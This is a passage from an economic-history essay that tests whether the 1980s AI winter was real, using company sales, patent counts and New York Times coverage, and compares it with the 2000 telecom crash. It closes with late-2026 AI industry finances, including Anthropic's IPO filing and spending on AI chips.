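The combined share is 21% on the narrow count and 32% on the broad one. Both are well below the 44% threshold in the example, but that threshold depends on the example's sales figures. The share has to exceed the loss in labelled sales divided by the gain in unlabelled sales. If unlabelled sales had risen to 200 instead of 90, a share of just over 20% would have been enough. Nobody seems to have measured total unlabelled sales for the 1990s, so the real threshold is unknown.

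The market for Lisp machines was worth about $200 million in 1986 and had almost disappeared ten years later. The AI sales of HNC, ILOG and Nuance would have replaced between a quarter and a third of that amount, before adjusting for inflation. Many other firms sold such techniques, so they could fairly easily have supplied the remaining $130–150 million or so.

The Commerce Department counted neural networks and speech recognition as part of the AI market, so the vendors' totals already include some sales of this kind. Adding all of HNC's early revenue to those totals would probably count part of it twice.

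These sales also came too late to offset what Symbolics and Teknowledge lost in 1987 and 1988. Falcon dates from 1992, ILOG took in only $8.2 million in the year to June 1993, and SRI's telephone software got its first large customer in 1996. If the winter ended in 1993, as the encyclopedia says, relabelled sales of this sort mostly came after it. They count as evidence against a winter only if one accepts a much longer slump, like the one Haigh describes, and in that case they suggest that its commercial part ended early.

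Even the narrow count may be too high, because it includes the full price of each product. Falcon also included a database, a workstation for fraud investigators, hand-written rules and regular support. A better measure would be how much less customers would have paid for the same product with an older technique. If a bank paid $1 million for Falcon and would have paid $600,000 for a version that used conventional statistics, the share attributable to AI would be 40%.

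HNC believed that most of its products sold at a premium to competitors' products, which suggests that customers valued something distinctive in them. This may have been the data rather than the neural network, since a rival with the same algorithm but no data would have had little to sell. HNC trained its models on transaction records that card issuers supplied, and it listed access to unique databases among the main competitive factors in its market.

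### Fixing the definition in advance

A more basic objection to this exercise is that a broad enough definition of AI rules out a winter. If any useful program can count as AI once someone traces it back to an AI researcher, then AI sales never fell, because sales of useful software kept rising. The Commerce Department came close to this definition when it credited AI research with spreadsheets and e-mail.

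The best reply is to fix the definition of AI before looking at the sales. One could list the techniques that AI textbooks and conferences covered in 1985, such as rule-based inference, constraint solving, speech recognition and computer vision, and count only products whose main function depends on one of them. At ILOG this would include Solver and Rules and exclude Views and CPLEX. Under this definition, a company's AI sales could fall even while the company grew. ILOG's would have fallen to zero if its customers had bought only graphics libraries.

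Revisionists tend to forget that a fixed definition also has to apply at the start of the period. Character readers were already on sale in 1985 under their own name, so unlabelled sales did not begin at zero, and leaving them out greatly overstates later growth. Suppose they began at 30 in the earlier example. The total then grows only if 60 + 90*a* exceeds 100 + 30*a*, which raises the required share from 44% to 67%.

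Neural networks are the hardest case for such a list. They were out of favor with most AI researchers in the early 1980s, and someone drawing up a list in 1985 could reasonably have left them out. HNC itself defined them for investors as a family of "nonlinear, statistical modeling techniques". Excluding them removes Falcon and the check readers, and lowers the narrow count for the three companies from $46 million to $20 million. The fixed definition is meant to keep out hindsight, so the fact that most later AI was built on neural networks is not a reason to include them. It is sensible to publish the count both with and without them.

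### AI's share of the software market

AI sales could also have grown in dollars while shrinking as a share of the software business. Computers were spreading quickly through offices in these years, and sales of almost every kind of software were rising. A company that grew by 5% a year was losing market share.

The Commerce Department found that AI vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, which implies growth of at least 15% a year. If business software as a whole grew by 12% a year, a plausible rate for the period, it would have grown by 76% over the five years, and AI would have gained a modest amount of market share. If all software grew by 15% a year, AI would barely have kept its market share. With Symbolics included, AI revenue grew by little more than 10% over the five years and fell by more than a third relative to the software market, though this comparison isn't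 entirely fair because Symbolics mainly sold hardware. Oracle's revenue grew about fivefold over roughly the same period.

Later in the decade, HNC, ILOG and Nuance all grew much faster than 15% a year, so their part of the AI market was surely gaining share, but it was still tiny. Their combined AI revenue was at most about 0.5% of Microsoft's sales, which were more than $14 billion in its 1998 fiscal year.

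Even at HNC, AI lost ground in relative terms. Falcon's sales rose by about 74% between 1996 and 1998, but HNC's total revenue rose by 150%, so Falcon's share of it fell from 21% to under 15%. HNC warned investors that the card-fraud market was becoming saturated and that the company might have to rely more on sales abroad.

These growth rates also suffer from survivorship bias, since all three companies did well enough to go public. They may include sales taken from rivals, too. Nestor, another neural network company, sued HNC in November 1998 for patent infringement and for illegally obstructing its card-fraud detection business. HNC called the complaint baseless. If HNC won some of its customers at Nestor's expense, then part of Falcon's growth came from another AI seller and did not enlarge the market.

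## Patents, press coverage and testimony about the name

The accounts of HNC, ILOG and Nuance cannot show how common relabelling was across the industry. A broader test tracks AI techniques under any name alongside the words "artificial intelligence" over the same years. If companies kept the techniques but dropped the name, measures of the techniques should hold up after 1987 while measures of the name fall. If companies gave up the techniques too, both should fall.

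Patents are a good record of techniques because applicants have to describe how their inventions work. The longest study of the name "artificial intelligence" tracks its use in a newspaper.

### How researchers count AI patents

Patent examiners give every application codes for its technical features. Companies don't choose these codes, so the codes can help identify an expert system even if its maker calls it "business logic". But AI inventions are spread over several hundred codes, and people disagree about what counts as AI.

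WIPO (2019), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, combined the codes with a long list of keywords. It counted patent families, each of which groups all the filings for one invention. By early 2018 it had found 339,828 AI families, about 0.6% of all patent families.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) trained neural networks to identify AI patents, as Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) describe in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*. For each of eight technologies, including speech, vision and knowledge processing, the researchers collected patents that four separate classification systems all placed in the field, and a second set remote from the first. The networks learned from abstracts, claims and citations to tell the two sets apart, then estimated how likely each of 15.4 million American patents and applications published since 1976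 was to contain AI.

The office's first version, released in 2021, and the 2023 update often disagreed, so reviewers checked a sample of the disagreements by hand. In that sample, 68% of the documents that the update labelled as AI really were AI, compared with 50% for the first version. The update caught 79% of the AI documents, and the first version caught 21%. The sampled documents all dated from 2019, so the check is little guide to accuracy on a patent from 1985, whose author would have used a different vocabulary.

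The number of AI patents counted depends heavily on the method used to identify them. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four methods to the same American patents, granted between 1990 and 2019: WIPO's method, the first version of the USPTO's method, a plain keyword search, and a search for patents that cite scientific papers on AI. The totals ranged from 67,187 to 595,047, and only 1.4% of the patents identified by at least one method were identified by all four. The team's keyword count changed to about 54,000 in the published version, *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025).

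The keyword list also reflects hindsight. It comes from a 2018 study and includes "deep learning", "robot" and "sensor network", but not "expert system", so a search with these words would miss many patents on the main commercial AI technique of the 1980s.

### AI patents after 1987

WIPO finds that interest in AI, measured by patents and scientific papers, has grown constantly since the early 1980s. Its report includes a conventional timeline of the field with a second winter from 1987 to 1993, but does not describe any fall in patenting in those years. The report's totals and growth rates for later years imply that about 80,000 patent families date from before 2006, an average of roughly 3,000 a year from 1980 to 2005, compared with 55,660 in 2017.

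These figures cannot show whether the first AI winter was real in commercial terms. WIPO dates the first AI patent filings to Japan in the early 1980s and the first character recognition filings to the same decade, but companies had been selling character readers since the 1950s. Its search probably misses most older inventions because their records contain less searchable text. Better records may also explain some of the growth in the early 1980s.

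Patent filings for expert systems grew more slowly than those for AI as a whole. Filings for expert systems and fuzzy logic have been steady since the late 1980s, with a moderate rise in the 2010s. They did not collapse, but patenting in general was growing, so expert systems became a smaller part of it. Most of the growth in AI patents must have come from other techniques. This matches the sales record, in which the old AI businesses shrank while different ones grew.

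Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, tested worldwide patenting from 1980 to 2018 for structural breaks (abrupt changes in a series) and found most of them after 2010. A sharp fall around 1987 should have shown up as a break, but the test may have missed it because the early numbers were tiny compared with the later boom.

A worldwide count can also hide a fall in one country. Japanese applicants filed a sizeable share of early AI patents, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ran until 1992. If American companies filed fewer patents in 1988 while Japanese companies filed more, the total could have kept rising.

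### Shares of a growing total

Software patents became much more common in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because American courts made software easier to patent. A rising number of AI patents may therefore reflect a change in the law or the growth of computing. For example, if an office grants 100 AI patents out of 1,000 computing patents in one year, and 200 out of 3,000 ten years later, the number of AI patents has doubled but their share of computing patents has dropped from 10% to less than 7%.

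The table compares average yearly growth in the number of patents granted in the United States, using figures from Hötte and colleagues.

| Patents counted | 1990–1999 | 2000–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by keywords | 21% | 6% |
| AI, by citations to AI papers | 26% | 10% |
| AI, by WIPO's method | 16% | 9% |
| AI, by the USPTO's method | 20% | 9% |
| All computing | 19% | 8% |
| All patents | 6% | 1% |

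Whichever method one uses, AI patents grew far faster in the 1990s than patents in general. They made up about 1–2% of all American patents in that decade, and their share was rising. The patent office granted around 100,000 patents a year in the early 1990s, so one or two thousand of them a year were AI patents.

AI patents grew about as fast on average as computing patents, though a few exceptional years pull the averages up. In the median year of the 1990s, AI patents grew by 9%, 10% or 12% on three of the four methods, while computing patents grew by 16%. On the fourth method, which counts patents that cited AI papers, they grew by 27%. AI seems to have roughly kept its share of a booming field, as it had in the membership figures for the 1970s.

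Hötte and colleagues interpret a slowdown in their data between 1990 and the early 2000s as an AI winter. This is a loose use of the term, since the number of AI patents rose in most years. Growth dipped in the early 2000s, but patenting also dipped in many other fields.

These figures also count grants, which come some years after the application, so many patents granted in 1990 date from applications made in 1987 or 1988. The series covers most of the second winter, but it starts too late to show how much companies had been patenting before it.

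### Patents without products

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but doesn't require the owner to sell anything, and large companies often file patents mainly to protect themselves from rivals. WIPO counts applications as well as granted patents, so its totals include applications that patent offices rejected or applicants abandoned. WIPO found lawsuits over fewer than 1% of AI patents and suggests this may be partly because many of the products had not yet reached the market.

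Patent counts are just as likely to understate commercial AI work as to overstate it. A bank that wrote an expert system for its own loan officers had little reason to publish the details in a patent. Companies were still building many such systems for themselves in 1993, and most of that work probably does not appear in patent records.

Patents also lag behind research. For most machine learning techniques, WIPO finds that patents grew about ten years after scientific papers did. The AI patents of the early 1990s may therefore have come from research funded during the boom. If so, a cut in research around 1988 would have reduced patenting mainly in the late 1990s. The slower growth of the early 2000s could be a weak sign of this, but computing patents slowed by about as much, so an AI winter isn't needed to explain it.

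### "Artificial intelligence" in the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) draws on every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million. Fast and Horvitz kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", about 8,000. Three paid workers rated each paragraph for its relevance to AI and for its optimism or pessimism. Fast and Horvitz dropped the paragraphs with low relevance, counted the remaining articles for each year, and divided by the number of articles the newspaper published that year.

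AI's share of the coverage started to fall around 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and did not rise sharply until late 2009. The low point came two years after the date usually given for the end of the second winter. AI vendors' software revenue grew from 1988 to 1993 while the share of coverage was falling, so press attention was a poor guide to sales, at least in those years.

The articles did not become more pessimistic during the winter. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and Fast and Horvitz found this balance fairly consistent. The newspaper seems to have lost interest in AI without becoming more critical of it. However, complaints that the field was making too little progress were more common in the earlier years than in the 2010s.

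The study has some flaws as a measure of how the press used the name. Its search for "robot" brings in articles that never mention AI, so the series partly measures coverage of robots. It also begins in 1986, near the height of the boom, so it cannot show whether coverage fell below its 1980 level or only returned to it. The study also relies on one general newspaper, whose choice of stories depends on events. In the late 1990s, for example, chess was among the subjects most closely tied to AI because IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion.

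The study did not track the techniques separately, which is its main gap for this purpose. It would miss an article about telephone speech recognition that used none of the three search terms. If the revisionist account is right, such articles became more common as mentions of AI declined. Counting articles with "speech recognition", "neural network" or "data mining" in the same newspaper would test this directly.

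Company reports would reflect business more directly than newspapers do, but the Securities and Exchange Commission's electronic archive of them starts only in the mid-1990s. Large collections of online job advertisements start even later, so neither source can show how companies described their products in 1986.

### What the witnesses knew

The best-known evidence that people avoided the name is testimony, much of it from the 2000s. *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (Markoff, 2005), a New York Times article, covered a race in which five robot vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Later writers often cite it for its remark that some researchers and programmers stopped using the name "artificial intelligence" when the field was at its lowest, because they did not want to look like dreamers. Markoff was an experienced technology reporter and could have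 heard this from many researchers. But the remark doesn't include a number, and describing a low point makes the field's recovery more dramatic.

Markoff also described a move from logic and rules to probability and statistics. Researchers who made that move had a good reason to use a new name, because their work was different. Someone who gave up expert systems for statistical speech recognition in 1990, for example, may have stopped saying "AI" for that reason rather than to hide anything.

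Ray Kurzweil had founded companies that sold character readers and speech recognition, so he knew first-hand that customers kept buying such products. The newspaper article *Winning car needs no driver* quotes a much broader claim from his 2005 book, that if all AI systems stopped, "our economic infrastructure would grind to a halt". This may well have been true in 2005, but it would be equally true of databases or electric motors, and it does not show when companies bought the systems or what they paid. Kurzweil also argued in the book that technological progress was accelerating, so he had reason to play down a long slump.

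In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained about the "myth" that AI had failed, saying it was all around us. Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory and had co-founded iRobot, which launched its robot vacuum cleaner that year. He was unusually well placed to know what had come out of the laboratories, but he also had a strong interest in defending the field. His complaint was about AI's reputation, so it is only indirect evidence that anyone had changed a product's name.

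The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in 2006 that a lot of advanced AI had passed into general applications, and that people stop calling something AI once it is useful and common. Bostrom was a teenager when the Lisp machine market collapsed, so he was making a general observation, not recalling the period. His explanation does not require a winter, unlike Markoff's, in which people avoid the name because it is embarrassing.

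Witnesses from the time are more useful. The employee who told the 1984 panel about renaming expert systems was describing a decision in their own group. The reluctance Phillips found among financiers gave founders a clear motive to do the same. But HNC and LeCun's group were open about using neural networks. The stigma was real, but it seems to have attached more to the words "artificial intelligence" and "expert system" than to the techniques in general.

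### Whether the two series diverge

Between 1987 and 1995, AI's share of New York Times articles fell, while AI patents kept increasing worldwide and, from at least 1990, in the United States. This counts against the strongest form of the standard account, which predicts fewer patents after the late 1980s. It supports the relabelling explanation less strongly, because several other explanations fit the same pattern.

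The delay between research and patents is one alternative explanation, and the general boom in computing patents is another. Journalists may also have lost interest in the subject because it was no longer new, whatever companies were calling their products. Perhaps the most serious alternative is that many of the inventions had never carried the name, so their makers had no label to drop. Today's classifiers count character recognition and speech recognition as AI, but companies had often sold them as data-processing or telephone equipment.

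A better test would measure, for each year from 1980, what fraction of the patents that examiners classified as AI contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "expert system". If the fraction was high in 1986 and then fell within the same companies and techniques, relabelling was widespread. If it was low throughout, most of the growth came from businesses that had never been part of the AI industry. The second result looks more likely, because expert-system patents stayed flat while the total grew.

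## Evidence from the telecom and dot-com crash

Patents and newspaper articles are indirect evidence of AI use, and nobody counted working AI systems year by year in the 1980s. The crash that hit telecom and internet companies in 2000 is much better documented, so it can at least show whether use can keep rising through a severe commercial downturn.

### Sales and traffic from 1999 to 2004

In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the telecom boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They attribute the boom to changes in technology and regulation that made forecasting very difficult. The table compares share prices, the revenue of two equipment makers, what Americans paid for telecom services, and internet traffic.

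| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite share index, end of year | 4,069 | 2,471 | 1,950 | 1,336 | 2,003 | 2,175 |
| Cisco, year to July ($ billion) | 12.2 | 18.9 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 22.0 |
| Lucent, year to September ($ billion) | 27.0 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| US telecom service revenue ($ billion) | – | 292.8 | – | 292.3 | 291.1 | 291.7 |
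| World internet-protocol traffic (petabytes a month) | 28 | 84 | 197 | 405 | 784 | 1,477 |

The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology shares, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Lucent, which sold mainly to telephone companies, lost 71% of its revenue in three years. Cisco, which made the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, also sold to ordinary businesses, so its annual sales fell only 15%. The drop was more sudden than the annual figure suggests, because quarterly sales fell from $6.7 billion to $4.3 billion within six months. According to its *2004 Annual Report to Shareholders*, Cisco took a $2.2 billion charge for excess inventory in fiscal 2001 and lost $1.0 billion that year, even though its sales were higher than in any of the next three years.

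The equipment makers were losing orders because their customers had cut capital spending, the money that goes into long-lived assets such as cables and switches. The consultancy RHK put spending by North American wireline carriers at $92 billion in 2000 and about $66 billion in 2001, according to Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003* (2001). RHK expected a recovery by early 2003, but another firm, Infonetics, found that spending fell a further 22% in 2003, to $48.2 billion, according to Duffy (2004), in *Stable spending*. The two firms covered different groups of carriers, so their totals are not directly comparable, but the recovery clearly came later than RHK forecast.

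Use kept growing throughout. Cisco's traffic estimates in the table, as reproduced in Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*, show a more than fiftyfold increase in five years. Cisco had an interest in high numbers, but other measures also rose. The number of internet users worldwide roughly tripled, from under 300 million to around 900 million. Keefe (2004) counted 284 million American telecom connections in 1998 and 448 million in 2003, with mobile phones and data circuits providing most of the increase. US online retail sales rose from under $30 billion in 2000 to around $70 billion in 2004, even though Webvan, a grocery delivery company, went bankrupt in 2001.

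In his talk *What caused the telecom crash*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied internet traffic at AT&T and later at the University of Minnesota, concluded that telecom services had not crashed and that there was only "a real crash on the supplier side". His slides described total service revenue as still increasing, which was slightly too optimistic. Revenue in the US Census Bureau's *Telecommunications Industry* (2008) was flat from 2000 to 2004, a fall of nearly a tenth after inflation. Services did crash for long-distance and other toll carriers, which lost 32% of their revenue, while wireless companies gained 57%.

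### Why purchases can fall while use grows

Equipment makers' sales depend more on a network's growth than on its size. If carriers expand from 100 units of capacity to 150, they buy 50. If growth then slows to 20%, capacity reaches 180 and they buy only 30. Suppliers' sales fall 40% in a year when use rises 20%.

Replacing old equipment reduces the fall in sales. If a tenth of existing capacity wears out each year, carriers buy 60 units in the first year and 45 in the second, so sales fall by 25% instead of the 40% they would fall without replacements. Suppliers to a young network have few replacement sales to limit the drop.

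Capacity growth has to slow considerably before purchases decline. If capacity grew by a fraction *g* last year, purchases fall this year only if growth is below *g*/(1 + *g*). For example, growth would have to slow from 50% to below 33%, or from 100% to below 50%.

Growth in internet traffic never slowed that much. Cisco estimated that traffic grew by 135% in 2001 and by around 90% a year in 2003 and 2004. Each year added over 80% more new traffic than the year before. If carriers had bought just enough equipment for the new traffic, their orders would have kept rising, although falling prices could have kept suppliers' revenue down.

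Carriers had bought far more capacity than they needed. Suppose a carrier with 100 units of traffic and 100 of capacity expects tenfold growth and expands to 1,000. If traffic only doubles each year, to 200, 400 and then 800, the carrier still has room after three years. Its supplier sells it 900 units in the first year and none in the next two, even though traffic keeps doubling.

### The claim that traffic doubled every three months

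During the boom, executives commonly said that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. The head of Level 3, which owned a large fiber network, told financial analysts in 2000 that this proved supply could not keep up with demand. UUNET, the internet subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom, gave the period as 100 days. Galbi's *Growth in the "New Economy"* notes that the US Department of Commerce repeated UUNET's estimate in April 1998, citing another company's white paper. (The same department had published the 1994 assessment of the AI industry.)

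Simple arithmetic would have shown that Internet traffic was not doubling every three months. At that rate, it would have grown 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that each of 500 million users would then have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

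Internet traffic did grow at the 700% to 1,500% a year implied by the popular claim, but only for a short time in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it roughly doubled each year. Odlyzko admitted that much of the evidence for this was circumstantial, since most internet providers kept their statistics private. RHK estimated that growth was closer to 200% a year, which was still far below the rate implied by the popular claim.

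According to detailed records from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic on its link from the United States grew at a steady 88% a year between 1996 and 2001. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in late 1998, traffic grew faster only briefly. This evidence comes from one network, but it counts against the boom-time belief that new capacity would create its own demand.

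Many engineers knew the claim was false. Odlyzko later asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed, and summarized the replies in a 2010 message. By the late 1990s, experienced people at large networks had been sure that traffic was growing far more slowly, but they did not say so publicly. Some felt loyalty to colleagues, and the claim also helped them get money for equipment from their own companies. AT&T's internet business had been telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded its managers that the true figure was about twofold. Many seemed disappointed, although the lower figure meant that AT&T was gaining market share.

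Carriers also applied the exaggerated growth rate to their whole networks, although the public internet was only a small part of them. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* divides the bandwidth of US long-distance networks at the end of 1997 into three parts. The last column applies the growth rates over four years.

| Use of the network | Share in 1997 | Growth per year | Size four years later |
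|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate. Over the same period, carriers increased the miles of fiber in their networks fivefold, and new equipment that sent many colors of light through a single fiber raised what each fiber could carry about 100-fold. Together these increased potential capacity about 500-fold. Carriers still had to buy electronics to light each fiber, so the glut was worse in fiber than in routers or optical equipment.

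If internet traffic had grown tenfold a year, the total in the table would have been about 100,000 instead of 399, and a 500-fold expansion would have been too small. The building plans made some sense for carriers that believed the forecasts, though Odlyzko accuses the carriers of "willful disregard of real demand".

### From lost sales to bankruptcy

Debt made the overbuilding much more dangerous. Suppose a carrier borrows $1 billion at 10% interest to build a network. It expects annual revenue of $250 million and running costs of $100 million, leaving $150 million to cover $100 million in interest. Competitors build similar networks, so the price of capacity falls to half what the carrier had planned. Even if it sells 50% more capacity than planned, its revenue is only $187.5 million. After running costs it has $87.5 million, which is not enough to pay the interest. Without debt, the same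 company would have earned less than its shareholders expected but stayed in business.

The network still exists after bankruptcy. If a new owner buys it for $200 million and wants a 10% return, it needs revenue of only $120 million, so it can cut prices by another third. That puts pressure on rivals that still owe the full cost of their networks. Lenders also become more cautious, so carriers that had planned to borrow for the next round of equipment have to cancel their orders.

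Some suppliers had also lent to their customers. When a customer that had borrowed from Lucent failed, Lucent lost the money it had lent as well as future sales. Lucent set aside $2.2 billion in fiscal 2001 and $1.3 billion in 2002 for bad debts and customer loans.

Global Crossing, which owned undersea and long-distance cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, although Odlyzko notes that its legitimate revenue from data services had been increasing. WorldCom filed in July, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had inflated its profits by billions of dollars through false accounting, so debt and overcapacity do not fully explain its failure. McLeodUSA, a telephone company worth more than $5 billion before the crash, went bankrupt in 2002 and again in 2005, according to Caslon Analytics.

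Buyers of failed networks benefited from the losses. ST Telemedia, a Singapore company, bought a majority of Global Crossing for $250 million. Customers benefited too. Odlyzko estimated that by late 2002 it cost an internet provider only about $3 a month to carry a home broadband user's traffic over the backbone. Services that needed a lot of bandwidth, such as online video, could later take advantage of those low prices. But some of the fiber probably never carried any traffic, because better fiber came on the market before it was needed.

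### Comparison with the 1980s AI bust

| | Telecom, from 2000 | AI, from about 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Size before the fall | $92 billion of capital spending by North American wireline carriers | About $200 million of Lisp machine sales |
| Fall at a major supplier | Lucent's revenue, 71% in three years | Symbolics' product sales, 45% in two years |
| Main cause | Too much capacity, built on exaggerated forecasts | Cheaper ordinary computers, high maintenance costs and inflated expectations |
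| Debt | Heavy at many new carriers | Apparently light, with most money from shareholders |
| Use | Traffic roughly doubled each year | Total unknown, with about a third of one group of early systems thriving in 1992 |
| What remained | Networks that new owners could run | Machines that ordinary computers had overtaken |
| Recovery | Cisco nearly complete by 2004, Lucent far from it | Partial for software vendors, none for Lisp machine makers |

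The telecom market was several hundred times as large as the AI market, which is one reason analysts measured it so carefully. Its size also meant that the crash could spread through lenders and suppliers in a way that the AI bust could not. Symbolics had one debt-like burden, its ten-year office leases, but its failure threatened few other companies.

The causes also differed. A telecom carrier with spare capacity stopped buying routers for a while and resumed when its network filled up. Someone who had replaced a Lisp machine with a Sun workstation had no reason to return to Symbolics. The closest telecom parallel to the Lisp machine's decline is probably the long-distance business, which lost $32 billion of annual revenue between 2000 and 2004 while wireless companies gained $36 billion. People were still making calls, just as many programmers who left Lisp machines were still building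 expert systems.

Assets bought cheaply from failed companies were less useful in AI than in telecom. The buyer of a fiber network could carry more traffic without knowing why its first owner had laid each cable. An expert system was less useful without the people who knew its rules, and a bankruptcy sale could not supply them.

### How far the comparison goes

The telecom and dot-com crash was a well-measured commercial collapse in which use did not fall. Falling revenue at Symbolics or Teknowledge is therefore weak evidence that companies were giving up on AI.

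But one case isn't enough to tell how often the two diverge. The telecom crash is also a biased choice, because people remember it partly for the surprising growth of the internet afterwards. Internet traffic was unusually easy to measure, and it could grow through millions of small decisions by people who already had a connection. Adding another expert system usually meant starting a new project, so there is less reason to expect that use of expert systems would have grown by itself. Growth in traffic also doesn't show whether each additional gigabyte was worth much to anyone.

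Iridium, a satellite telephone company backed by Motorola, failed during the telecom boom because too few people wanted its expensive phones. It went bankrupt in August 1999, nine months after its launch. Investors had put in about $6 billion, and according to Caslon Analytics the new owners paid $25 million. Global Crossing also went bankrupt, but it had a growing data business, so bankruptcy alone does not show whether a company's business was growing.

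## What current indicators say about a future downturn

By early December 2026, the AI industry showed some of the signs that accompanied earlier busts. Share prices had dropped since October, and three of the largest buyers of AI chips were spending more cash than they took in. But revenue and use were still rising fast.

### Anthropic's accounts and commitments

The best evidence on the finances of a leading AI laboratory comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and filed to go public on October 26, 2026. The table compares two half-years, using the filing's figures as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

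| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.2 | 16.3 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Cash from operations | −1.5 | 3.9 |

Anthropic's revenue growth was also speeding up. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts revenue at $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

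Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest any company has recorded. Most of this, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. The operating loss, which is a better guide to the business, was about 4 cents for every dollar of revenue, compared with 22 cents at the four listed AI vendors that the Commerce Department studied for 1988–1993.

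Anthropic's preferred figure is an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes the cost of shares given to employees and some charitable donations. Paying staff in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders, so this figure somewhat overstates profit.

Computing capacity is Anthropic's largest expense. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning about $2.08.

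The main risk is what Anthropic has promised to pay later. Seven contracts for computing capacity and equipment, with partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, total $630 billion. About 70% of that ($441 billion) is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, puts total commitments at about $800 billion, presumably by counting more types of obligation.

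If the non-cancellable $441 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $44 billion a year, nearly all of its annual revenue of $46 billion at the second-quarter rate. Over five years, it would owe $88 billion a year, almost twice that revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, but it can grow far more slowly than it has been. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, which raised about $81 billion more. Together, these would cover a little under half of the $441 billion.

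Other contracts are easier to leave. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, though either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The contract would be worth $45 billion to SpaceX over three years, but less than $4 billion of that is guaranteed at any one time, so SpaceX risks losing most of the expected revenue if Anthropic leaves early.

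Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated. Five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. But 11,900 businesses now each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

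OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private and does not publish comparable accounts. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. OpenAI could miss those targets and still be growing quickly.

### Cloud companies and chip makers

AI chip makers depend on the capital spending of a few large internet and cloud companies, much as telecom equipment makers depended on the carriers. The carriers were heavily in debt, so the comparison looked weak during the years when the cloud companies could pay for their data centers out of profits, but it now looks stronger. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that AI spending had turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon by the third quarter of 2026. A company with negative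 cash flow must draw on its reserves, borrow, or sell shares to keep building at the same rate.

Borrowing was also becoming more expensive. In early December the US government was paying about 5% on ten-year debt, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days. For a company that borrows $50 billion, each extra percentage point costs $500 million a year.

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have large, profitable businesses in advertising, retail and cloud computing. Global Crossing had no such businesses. If demand for AI fell short of their expectations, the three companies could cut construction and soon have spare cash again, but their suppliers would lose sales. Their financial strength therefore makes a wave of bankruptcies less likely without making chip sales any safer.

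Chip sales were still growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If installed capacity is also growing 2.5-fold a year, purchases would start to fall once that growth slowed from 150% a year to less than 60%, by the same arithmetic as in the telecom crash.

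Suppliers' revenue could fall sooner than that, because computing power gets cheaper. A chip maker that sells 40% more computing power at a 35% lower price per unit earns 9% less revenue.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has another weakness. According to Phoenix, investors were asking how its management would handle interconnected investments and financial guarantees worth billions of dollars. If a chip buyer failed after Nvidia had guaranteed its debts, Nvidia would lose both a customer and the money it had to pay on the guarantee, a double loss like Lucent's.

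The closest match to the new telecom carriers is probably a company like CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them. It has no advertising or retail business to fall back on.

### Use and its effect on profits

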